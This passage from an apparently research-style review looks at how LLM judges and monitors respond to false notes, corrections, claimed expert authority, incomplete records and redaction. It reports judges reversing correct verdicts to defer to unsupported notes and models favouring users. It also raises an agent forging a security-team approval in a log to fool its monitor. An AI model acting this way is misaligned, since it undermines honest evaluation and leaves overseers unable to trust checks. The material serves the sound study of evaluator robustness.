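Even an immediate correction did not fully restore performance, although the larger models recovered most of it. Corrections later in the reasoning helped less. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth of the steps could leave accuracy lower than no correction.

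Models also have trouble recovering from their own early mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step was wrong, its final answer usually was too. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers cut off Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at competition maths problems at different points and let the model continue. It often recovered when the cut came early, but seldom when it came late. Similarly, the students who wrote explanations of a firefighter's success held on to the reasons they had built on false evidence after the evidence was discredited.

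Late statements can also strongly influence a model, depending on how the reasoning is laid out. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that errors near the beginning did the most damage in one set of problems, while errors near the end did the most damage in another set, where the reasoning finished by stating an answer. When researchers gave a small model faulty reasoning that ended with the right answer, it still answered correctly 95% of the time. A late correction might therefore work if it states the right verdict outright, although the model may just be copying that verdict.

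The order of the material that a model reads before it starts to reason can also matter. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models relied too heavily on wrong forecasts from a tool, and did better when the contrary evidence came after the forecast. This is compatible with the maths results, and together they suggest putting the refutation after the false claim but before the evaluator begins its assessment. In the essay example, the office would withdraw its note before the judge starts listing signs of copying.

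Feng and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini to correct false claims in its first step and also instructed it to correct misinformation. Its accuracy with false equations rose from 85.6% to 95.7%, almost the same as its accuracy without them. But the untrained model had scored 98.0% without false equations, so the training and instruction closed the gap partly by making the model slightly worse on clean questions.

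### Judges that find the evidence and then defer

A judge with tools can gather the refuting evidence itself. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models the full record of an agent's work and tools to check the result, for example by running code, querying databases or inspecting files. Each judge had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict from the judge's. The note had no evidence behind it, and nobody retracted it.

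The researchers took the majority verdict from three runs with the note and, separately, from three runs without it, which limits the effect of chance. The table shows how each judge's accuracy would change if a false note contradicted every verdict the judge would otherwise have got right.

| Judge model | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 47.0% |
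| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 50.5% |

Opus went from the most accurate judge to the least accurate. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and correctly filled in, then failed the agent anyway, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". In two thirds to three quarters of the cases where the two Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, they likewise interpreted the evidence correctly but gave more weight to the expert's supposed opinion.

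Liu and Gao's refutations may have worked partly because their auditor deferred to them. The auditor received a statement that a separate check had found a contradiction, and may have accepted it much as it had accepted the original assurance. If so, a mistaken refutation could be just as persuasive.

In four of the five sets of tasks, false notes that the agent had failed reversed more correct verdicts than false notes that it had succeeded. Liu and Gao found the opposite with code. The false notes of failure probably had more effect because a claim about unmet requirements is too vague for the judge to disprove with a single check. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files into new folders, but then failed it because some of the placements were "debatable". The exception among the five sets consisted of software repairs with tests the judge could run, which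 make a false claim of failure easier to disprove. Brown and colleagues also suspect that the models may have been trained on this well-known set.

Vague suspicions also misled AI auditors in *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026), which asked them to trace defects through a chain of AI agents. The auditors read reports in which agents could name the step they suspected. When nothing was wrong but an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases when the agents ran on one model and 62.6% when they ran on another. It blamed no one in the 7,996 sound cases where no agent had raised an alarm. The auditors were far readier to repeat other agents' suspicions than to form their own.

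Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most effective was a one-line warning that any earlier review might be unreliable. With the warning, the note reversed 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. The researchers knew what kind of note to expect when they wrote the warning, so it might work less well against other misleading text. Another remedy, a second pass that overturned a failing verdict if it cited no specific failure, only reduced the share to 16%. Unlike the check in Liu and Gao's experiment, the second pass came after the verdict and had no tools for examining the work.

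The note was sometimes right, so the one-line warning also prevented some useful corrections. The note corrected 30% of the verdicts that the judge would otherwise have got wrong, but only 12% when the warning was added. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from a useful check that the judge had skipped without the note.

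## Telling a true correction from a false one

An evaluator that accepts every correction will accept false ones too. If the plagiarism office can clear a student by withdrawing its note, so can anyone who successfully poses as the office. Two rates measure how well an evaluator revises its verdicts. The repair rate is the share of wrong verdicts that become right after a true correction, and the spoiling rate is the share of right verdicts that become wrong after a false one.

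### More verdicts to spoil than to repair

Suppose a judge has given 1,000 pass-or-fail verdicts, of which 900 are right, and someone tells it that every one of them is wrong. The correction is true for 100 verdicts and false for 900. If the judge reverses 60% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones, it repairs 60 and spoils 90. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, even though it was six times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one.

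Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the general rule. Challenging everything raises accuracy only if

starting accuracy < repair rate ÷ (repair rate + spoiling rate)

Here the threshold is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 86%, and the judge started above it. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. If a judge is right 90% of the time, it must change its wrong verdicts at no less than nine times the rate of its right ones, or revision lowers its accuracy. Even if it corrected every mistake, its accuracy would fall if it also changed more than about 11% of its right verdicts to wrong ones.

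The rule assumes that every verdict gets challenged. If the same judge receives 100 true corrections and only 100 false ones, it fixes 60 verdicts and spoils 10. An evaluator can therefore accept corrections much more readily from an office that rarely makes mistakes than from students who all contest their grades.

Lee measured how often four small open models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones when challenged. The models were answering multiple-choice questions, not acting as judges. After each answer, the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B started with 66% of its answers right. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and spoiled 13.6% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 points. When it had only 96 tokens, it repaired 12.3% and spoiled 8.4%, and its accuracy did not clearly change. A challenge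 that offers no evidence can therefore help a model that has room to reason.

If starting accuracy were 90%, the rates for the longer replies would lower it by about 8 points. But the rates depend on the questions. On an easier set, where Qwen3-4B started at 85.9%, it changed only 3.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and still gained 3.9 points overall.

Making a model more resistant to correction doesn't solve the problem. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal states and reduced its spoiling rate from 6.1% to zero when it answered without reasoning. But its repair rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy stayed the same. A model that resists outside correction also has to find its own mistakes, and small models rarely do. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) found that three small models spontaneously withdrew between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers, depending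 on the model and the questions. The models could recognise all of these wrong answers as errors when asked about the facts separately.

### Judges challenged after the verdict

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each judge which answer was better in 100 pairs. Repeating the comparison changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. The researchers then argued for whichever answer the model had rejected by expressing doubt about the verdict, claiming that outside experts disagreed with it, or giving reasons to prefer the other answer.

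The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% when the challenge claimed expert authority. For the 86 pairs with a known human preference, the researchers counted a verdict as right if it matched that preference. The judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. Since 68% of the verdicts were right at first, every 100 challenges introduced about 31 errors and corrected about 17. By Lee's rule, challenges with these reversal rates would improve accuracy only for a judge that started with fewer than 55% of its verdicts right.

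The judges' stated confidence and explanations were not much help in spotting unreliable verdicts. The judges always reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100, and after a reversal they usually wrote a new justification that shared little with the old one. They also reversed more often on difficult cases. The reversal rate was 43% for pairs on which the two judges had originally agreed and 75% for pairs on which they had disagreed.

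Dutta and Moharir summarise a judge's resistance in a robustness score:

score = 1 − ½ × (share of verdicts reversed + extra movement towards the answer named in the challenge)

The judges scored about 0.51 in this test. Every challenge named the answer the judge had rejected, so each reversal counted as movement towards the named answer. In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to name regardless of the verdict. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, with no net movement towards the named answer, and the score rose to 0.903. The score therefore depends heavily on how the challenger chooses which answer to name.

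In the second test, the figures imply that judges abandoned the answer supported by the challenge slightly more often than they switched to it. This would be strange if the arguments had simply persuaded them. Perhaps they took any challenge as a sign that they had made a mistake, especially since the appeal to authority mentioned experts disagreeing.

A more basic weakness is that the score penalises changing a wrong verdict to a right one as much as the reverse. A judge that never changed a verdict would score a perfect 1, even if half its verdicts were wrong and the challenger had proof of the errors.

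*Jagged Judges* (2026) separates harmful reversals, which turn a right verdict into a wrong one, from those that correct a wrong verdict. At the strongest level of pressure, 70% of reversals were harmful, compared with 56% to 63% at the other levels. These shares don't show that right verdicts are easier to overturn. In Dutta and Moharir's experiment, wrong verdicts were more likely to change, but 64% of reversals were still harmful because there were more right verdicts to begin with.

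In *Jagged Judges*, judges that chose between two labels tended to reverse their verdict at the first challenge or not at all, while those using a rating scale gradually changed their ratings over several turns. A student who keeps contesting an essay score might therefore get it changed even if the first challenge fails.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared how readily peer pressure misleads models with how readily it corrects them. Four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw answers without reasons from six simulated peers, and answered again.

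| Model | Right answers spoiled when all peers agreed on a wrong one | Wrong answers repaired when all peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers compared these rates with those in a mixed group, where three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the rate of harmful revision was 47.3 percentage points higher than the mixed group's 15.6%. When they all agreed on the right answer, the rate of beneficial revision was only 18.8 points higher than the mixed group's 32.7%.

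This comparison exaggerates the difference. The mixed group already favoured the right answer, so making all the peers right only doubled its support from three votes to six. Making them all wrong removed those three votes and gave six to one wrong answer. The rates in the table are closer together, and the remaining gap may partly reflect the fact that, as Qu and colleagues point out, the questions a model gets wrong at first are probably harder. Qwen2.5-7B showed no such gap and went along with its peers almost every time. The experiment does show that none of the four models combined a high repair rate with a low spoiling rate.

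Common prompts for better reasoning also failed to make models both resist wrong answers and accept right ones. Asking models to think step by step reduced the spoiling rate from 63.9% to 36.5% when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but also made models less likely to accept right answers. Asking them to reconsider at the end reduced the spoiling rate to 41.2%, but the repair rate when peers unanimously gave the right answer fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. This second prompt mostly made models return to their original answers, whether those were right or wrong.

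### A false correction next to true evidence

Those peers offered only opinions, and a model might do better if it also had evidence to check a correction against. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj tested this in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), using 115 cases in which one of three small models had answered a factual question correctly and then given in to a user who insisted on a false answer. They then gave the model a true or a false correction, either alone or with a verified passage supporting the true answer. The table shows how many of the 115 replies contained the right answer, according to an automated grader.

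| Correction | Alone | With true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True | 110 | 114 |
| False | 7 | 33 |

The stricter grader that the researchers mainly relied on counted 108 right answers after a true correction alone and 24 after a false correction with true evidence. The result was similar when the model had not given in to anyone beforehand. Of 115 answers that were initially right, only 22 were still right after a false correction that came with evidence against it.

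These models mostly adopted whatever the correction asserted. A test with only true corrections would have missed this and shown a repair rate above 90%. The evidence in the context helped, but not nearly enough. Stronger models may weigh it better, since these had at most 8 billion parameters. Liu and Gao's code auditor also relied on explicit statements, and did better when told outright that the code contradicted a false note. A false correction can mislead a model that relies on such statements.

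### Who makes the claim

One reason to believe a correction is that it comes from somebody who should know. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how much the apparent source matters to four recent models: Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The researchers took factual questions that a model answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who supposedly endorsed it.

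The models followed an expert or a textbook far more often than the user, and the user more often than an unnamed third person. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. *Pushback in a Haystack* similarly found that models resisted false statements less when the statements came from a textbook than from a friend.

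Shapira and colleagues think that much of this deference is ordinary updating on new information, which goes wrong when the model gives a claim more weight than it deserves. Researchers often explain it instead as sycophancy, meaning that the model tailors its answer to please the user. To test that explanation, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief swayed the models about as much as before, so trying to please that user can't be the main reason.

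On this view, yielding to a credible source can be reasonable even when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an essay should pass, and a source that gets nine in ten such verdicts right says it should fail. If the source's errors are independent of the judge's, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a pass to 31%, so the judge should change its verdict. An experimenter who uses only questions the model first answered correctly, and challenges those answers only with false claims, will count every such change as a failure.

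This defence depends on the source being genuine. The models in the experiment saw only a sentence saying that a professor or a textbook endorsed the answer, and anyone can write such a sentence. Most of them also gave a user's report of a lookup tool's answer nearly as much weight as the same answer from the tool itself. This is dangerous for a monitor, because the agent it watches may be able to write in the log that the security team has approved a deletion. The monitor has to verify that the message came from the team, and a label inside the text can't establish that.

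A model that resists users' suggestions can also reject good corrections. In a test where half the claims would have corrected a mistake, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus looks better at resisting manipulation but worse at accepting good corrections. Prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less likely to accept suggestions from reliable sources.

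Deferring to users and accepting true corrections seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models then deferred less, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities stayed largely intact.

### Corrections missing from the record

An evaluator can also go wrong because a correction never reaches the record it relies on. For example, a newer technical standard may replace an older one without anyone updating the list of replacements. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used internet standards documents to study what judges do in this situation.

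Each judge received an answer that cited an old document and had to decide whether that document was still current on a given date. It could read the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and the newer one. The researchers had removed explicit statements that the newer document replaced the old one, so the judge had to infer this. When they also supplied the right entry from the amendment record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations.

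The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, which left no sign in it that 24 of the outdated documents had been replaced. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to these documents each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
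| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with the texts alone, and the drop was large even though the record's statement, "no replacement recorded", was true. Trusting the record was defensible because nothing in the context suggested that it had gaps, but the judges also had evidence of the replacement.

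If the texts alone are the clean baseline and the warning is the correction, the residual fraction after the "in force" entry is 0 for GPT-5.5 and Claude, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.62 for Gemma. The warning worked better for the first three judges than the warning about earlier scores did for GPT-4.1 on a single summary. It identified a specific defect in the record, and the judges had other evidence to use. Labelling the record an unverified note also restored most of the lost catches for the same three judges, though Claude's improvement was too small to be conclusive with either the warning or the label.

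The remedies had a drawback when the record was correct. Some of the test answers cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so the citation was still valid. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 8 of 48 such citations and Gemini rejected 6. The record correctly listed these documents as in force, and with it neither judge rejected any. With the warning, they rejected 8 and 6 again. They seem to have gone back to relying on the texts, when it would have been better to weigh the record against the texts in each case.

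The judges almost never commented on the citations they missed because of the "in force" entry. The reply form gave them no way to report that the record and the texts disagreed, so the researchers added one in a later run. Gemini then reported a conflict in 14 of the 24 cases, Gemma in three, GPT-5.5 in two and Claude in none.

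## Removing the misleading text and starting again

Deleting a false note and starting a new run means the evaluator doesn't have to weigh the note against its correction. But this works only if the deletion removes every trace of the note and leaves enough material for a sound verdict.

### Pretending not to know

Asking a judge to disregard a fact means asking it to work out what it would have decided without that fact. Christian and Mazor compared this pretended ignorance with real ignorance. In their main experiment, the facts to disregard were a person's race and gender, which are true but should not affect a fair decision. Each of the 65 scenarios posed a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or give someone priority for a kidney transplant, and a yes always favoured the person.

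Each scenario came in eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 versions. The versions of a scenario were otherwise identical, unlike those in the older set on which the researchers based theirs. The older set also varied other wording, such as calling one 60-year-old military recruit "elderly" and another "young". The researchers also wrote a version of each scenario that left out race and gender and called the person "they", and used each model's answer to it as that model's clean baseline.

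They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and GPT-4.1. Both had to answer in one word, and the researchers measured how strongly each leaned towards yes:

response = ln(probability of yes ÷ probability of no)

The table shows the average difference in logits, ignoring direction, between the responses and the same model's blinded response. Each logit multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

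| What the model was asked to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Answer without discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers, and the instruction that described the goal most exactly gave the worst result. With GPT-4.1, a distance of 3.85 logits is a 47-fold change in the odds, and 9.24 logits is about a 10,000-fold change.

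For the last row, the researchers showed the model the full scenario and asked it to rewrite the text without race or gender. They inserted a correct rewrite as the model's own reply, then asked it to imagine that it had never seen the original and to judge the rewrite alone. GPT-4.1's answer still differed by 7.25 logits from the one it gave when it saw only the redacted text. The original was still in its context, and later text can't change the states the model has already computed.

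Some of the distance may come from the instructions themselves. Christian and Mazor don't report how the models answered when given the same instructions with a scenario that never mentioned race or gender. Without that comparison, the figures can't be adjusted for any effect of the instructions, and the remaining effect of race or gender could be smaller.

The instructions did reduce the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under all three plain instructions. With the redacted version in the conversation, neither race nor gender had a significant effect. Average bias can fall while the distance grows, because bias is the difference between groups, while distance is measured from the blinded response. Suppose a model's blinded response is 0, and by default it gives men +1 and women −1. The groups are 2 logits apart, and each is 1 logit from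 the blinded response. If an instruction moves both groups to +5, the difference between them disappears, but each is now 5 logits from the blinded response.

In the experiment, both models became more inclined to say yes overall when told to ignore race and gender. Similarly, a judge model told to disregard a plagiarism note could mark every accused student more generously.

### Did the decisions change?

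As with the pull of an old value in Ding's experiment, a large change in logits doesn't always change the decision. Moving from 5 to 10 raises the chance of a yes only from 99.3% to 99.995%, while the shorter move from −2 to +2 raises it from 12% to 88%. Perhaps the instructions only raised the probability of answers the models already favored.

If so, answers that leaned towards no should have moved further towards no. Christian and Mazor found the opposite when they asked the models what they would have decided without knowing the person's race and gender. The models became much more likely to say yes, particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer was no. The result in one scholarship scenario is also hard to explain as emphasis. By default, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits. Greater emphasis would have widened that lead, but when the model estimated what it would have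 said without that information, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits.

The instructions therefore did more than exaggerate existing answers. But Christian and Mazor don't report how many decisions changed, and the men and women might all have received the scholarship both before and after the reversal. The 9.24 logits are good evidence that GPT-4.1 couldn't reproduce its blinded answer, but they are weak evidence about how many people would have got a different outcome. A school that ran this test on essays would also need to count how many essays crossed the pass mark.

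Reading a verdict from the probabilities of a model's first word may also be unreliable. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested this method on judge models that chose between two responses. Three of the judges did not naturally begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs. Forcing a verdict from the first-word probabilities in these cases mostly selected whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses reversed 89.7% of these forced verdicts, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts the judges reached after writing out an answer. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so checking accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

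Christian and Mazor's models were less exposed to this error. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to say only yes or no, and they wrote the start of Qwen's sentence so that the next word had to be its answer. But the models gave these answers without reasoning first, and a judge that does reason first might come closer to its blinded verdict.

### Asking a copy that never knew

Unlike a person, a model can consult a version of itself that never received a particular piece of information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returned its reply. The copy received only that prompt, so if the prompt was properly redacted, the reply would show how the original model would have answered without the redacted information.

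The models didn't use the tool often. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted the copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 24% of the time. When asked what they would have decided without knowing them, Qwen consulted it 8% of the time and GPT-4.1 35%. When told not to discriminate, both models almost never consulted it.

Their redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but its pronouns revealed the gender in 33% of its requests under the instruction to ignore and 18% under the question about not knowing. For Qwen, the rates were 78% and 65%. Qwen also sometimes stated the person's race or gender. Some requests left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

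To find out what the models would do with a good blinded answer, the researchers redacted the scenarios themselves and supplied the copy's reply. The original model still knew the person's race and gender and could overrule the copy. The chance of a final yes was therefore:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after copy's no)

Both models overwhelmingly followed the blinded copy's answer. If the copy answers yes 70% of the time and the model follows it 95% of the time, the model answers yes with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, very close to the blinded 0.70. Under all three instructions, the models' answers were closer to their blinded answers than by default, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect.

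A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagreed about cleaning. Each model read both accounts and said whose side it would take, and was supposed to ignore which account was the user's. GPT-4.1 supported a position by 9.34 logits more when it was the user's, and Qwen by 16.10. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic changed its figure to −5.94, which meant it was now biased against the user. The other instructions left both models biased in the user's favour.

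Here, when the models were left to use the copy on their own, Qwen hardly ever consulted it, and GPT-4.1 often gave it too little information. When the researchers supplied a properly blinded answer, GPT-4.1 followed it 83% of the time if it favoured the user and 76% if it didn't. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. Both models were still biased towards the user, but much less than with instructions alone.

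Christian and Mazor describe the remaining bias as partly intentional, because the models overruled an unbiased answer they had just received. That may go too far, since whatever first drew a model towards the user's side could have kept doing so after the copy replied, without any intention to be unfair. A developer can compare the final answer with the copy's and have a person review every disagreement. A school could also just use the copy's score, and the note would then have no influence as long as the redaction was complete.

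### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a note leaves in place what the evaluator wrote after reading it. Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment with reasoning showed that this text can carry the note's influence on its own.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones when it is helping users rather than judging. In 150 real conversations continued by GPT-5.2, a second model found that 104 of 729 replies (14%) had wrongly carried something over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method and later asked for a different method. The new code kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

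For the 96 replies in the three most common categories, the researchers replaced all the model's earlier messages with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in every case, so the length of the conversation can't have been the main cause. The result probably overstates the benefit of replacing the messages, because some of these errors might also have disappeared if the researchers had rerun the model with its original messages.

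Removing all of a model's own messages made its responses only modestly worse in ordinary conversations, and one-sentence summaries often worked as well as the full text. But a summary can preserve an error. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes tests in which users revealed a task piece by piece and models often settled on a wrong interpretation early. A model that summarised these conversations faithfully, without being told to look for errors, did not point out a mistake in any of its 340 summaries. On 107 database problems, accuracy was 56.1% with the full conversation, 53.3% with the summaries, and 75.7% when a separate model rebuilt the task from the user's messages.

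The analyser is itself an evaluator, because it also checks the assistant's earlier work. It worked well only if it first established what the user wanted without seeing the assistant's messages. On a small set of hard maths problems, accuracy was 60% with no analyser, 80% with one that read only the user's messages at this stage, and 40% with one that also read the assistant's. Telling the analyser to rely only on the user's stated requirements didn't fully restore accuracy. These were single runs, but accuracy also fell sharply on code and database problems when the analyser could read the assistant's messages. A model that cleans up a contaminated record can evidently pick up the same errors.

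Deleting everything an evaluator has written can be just as damaging. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* also tested customer-service agents that diagnosed telephone faults. Three models completed between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history, but none when their own messages were removed. Those messages held the only record of their diagnostic results, so the models repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. If a judge model has run tests on a program, a restart should keep the results but remove the conclusions it drew under the influence of a false note.

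Restarting a conversation can also leave the agent's changes to files in place. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested a coding agent on four difficult problems in a mathematics library. If the agent gave three invalid replies in a row, the system discarded the conversation and started a new one with the original problem and a short summary of the changed files, which stayed as the agent had left them. None of the 20 attempts with this safeguard succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 56.7%. The safeguard stopped invalid replies from ending an attempt, as they had in 90% of the runs without it, but the agent then continued until it reached its limit.

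Bad edits in the retained files may have misled the restarted agent, but the experiment can't show that they did. The problems were so hard that the agent rarely solved them even from a clean start, and no one had given it false information. The experiment does show that starting a new conversation doesn't necessarily remove everything left from the earlier one. For a judge model, the retained material might be a saved draft score or a database entry that marks a student as suspect.

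False information can also come back from other documents. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write short articles about 12 facts, such as where NASA had held a briefing. The outside material they received contained three false accounts for every accurate one. After two rounds, one group of writers also received the previous round's articles, while a comparison group received more outside material instead. By the fifth round, 92 of the 96 articles in the first group contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 in the comparison group. However, 14 articles in the first group endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the comparison group. Articles often attributed the claim to other people. Six of the seven additional articles with the false claim came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so other models may show little or no increase.

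Liu then removed false details from earlier articles to see whether new ones would stop repeating them. One earlier article wrongly said that most community posts placed the NASA briefing in Houston. The edited version said only that they placed it "in one location". A model that received the edited article still wrote that most posts placed the briefing in Houston, because Houston still appeared in the outside material. Across the 12 facts, the number of articles that repeated a false claim without rejecting it went from 35 to 36 out of 48 in one sample and stayed at 36 in the other. The removal was limited, since many earlier articles did not qualify for editing and the outside sources stayed the same.

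A school could easily make the same mistake by deleting the plagiarism office's note but leaving an email in which a tutor mentions that the office "had concerns". The email doesn't accuse the student of anything, so a search for accusations could miss it. The school would have to trace where the note had gone and remove or correct every text that relied on it.

### Removing too much

Starting again is worthwhile only if the new attempt is likely to go well, as Jain and Vedam show with a simple calculation. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed if left alone. An alarm restarts 90% of the attempts that would fail and, by mistake, 10% of those that would succeed. If a restarted attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the overall success rate changes by:

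0.5 × 0.9 × *p* − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5*p* − 0.05

Restarting raises the success rate by 35 percentage points when *p* is 0.8 but lowers it by 5 points when *p* is 0, even though the alarm is equally accurate in both cases. An evaluator's chance of success after a restart depends partly on what remains in its context.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured what judges miss when they lack necessary material. In one example, a user asked what it would cost to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that its sources didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this careful reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the sources, it noticed that one gave a price per square foot.

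The researchers also asked three judges whether 1,100 claims had support in a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the extra capability did not make up for the missing document.

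A judge that lacks necessary material can also make the work it reviews worse. Kumar and colleagues had models write responses that had to satisfy requirements a program could check, such as a maximum length. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements. After the models revised them using criticism from a judge given only the responses, they met 70%. When the judge was also given the instructions, they met 88%. Telling the models to revise without any criticism produced 87%. Criticism from the judge given only the responses led the models to fix 90 failures but break 331 requirements they had already met.

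Few real judges would have so little information. In a follow-up, the judge saw the user's general request and was missing only the specific requirements. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points, so redacting too much could do serious harm even if it leaves the main question intact.

A judge may not need the whole source, though. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences most closely related to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source, and raised slightly more false alarms.

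Accurate extra material sometimes made judges worse. When a judge checked news summaries against the original article, it wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. Adding a good human-written summary raised this to 70%, apparently because the judge flagged true statements that summary had left out. But on questions with a single right answer, supplying that answer improved the judge's accuracy.

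Text should therefore stay in the context only if the evaluator needs it for this particular verdict, whether or not it is true. Even a false claim can be useful once somebody has checked it. Liu and Gao's code auditor found more flaws when it saw which claims the code contradicted than when the researchers withheld them. For the essay, the school should remove the mistaken plagiarism note but keep the assignment, the marking criteria and any sources the student was supposed to discuss.

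### Judging first and learning the context later

Sometimes an evaluator needs the information that could bias it. A fingerprint examiner must eventually see the suspect's print to compare it with the one from the crime scene. But an examiner who sees the suspect's print first may find its features in a smudged print from the scene. Forensic scientists reduce this risk by controlling the order in which examiners receive information.

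In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed such a procedure for DNA evidence. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a later form, linear sequential unmasking, in more detail. The examiner first studies only the evidence from the scene and records its distinctive features, then sees the suspect's material. She may revise her first analysis only within limits and must document any changes.

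An expanded version applies to other kinds of expert judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should receive only information relevant to their task, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, should examine the body before learning about the circumstances of the death. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly because a review found that circular reasoning had contributed to its misidentification of a suspect named Mayfield.

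Examiners change their minds when they learn the context. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had judged before, after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, though some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

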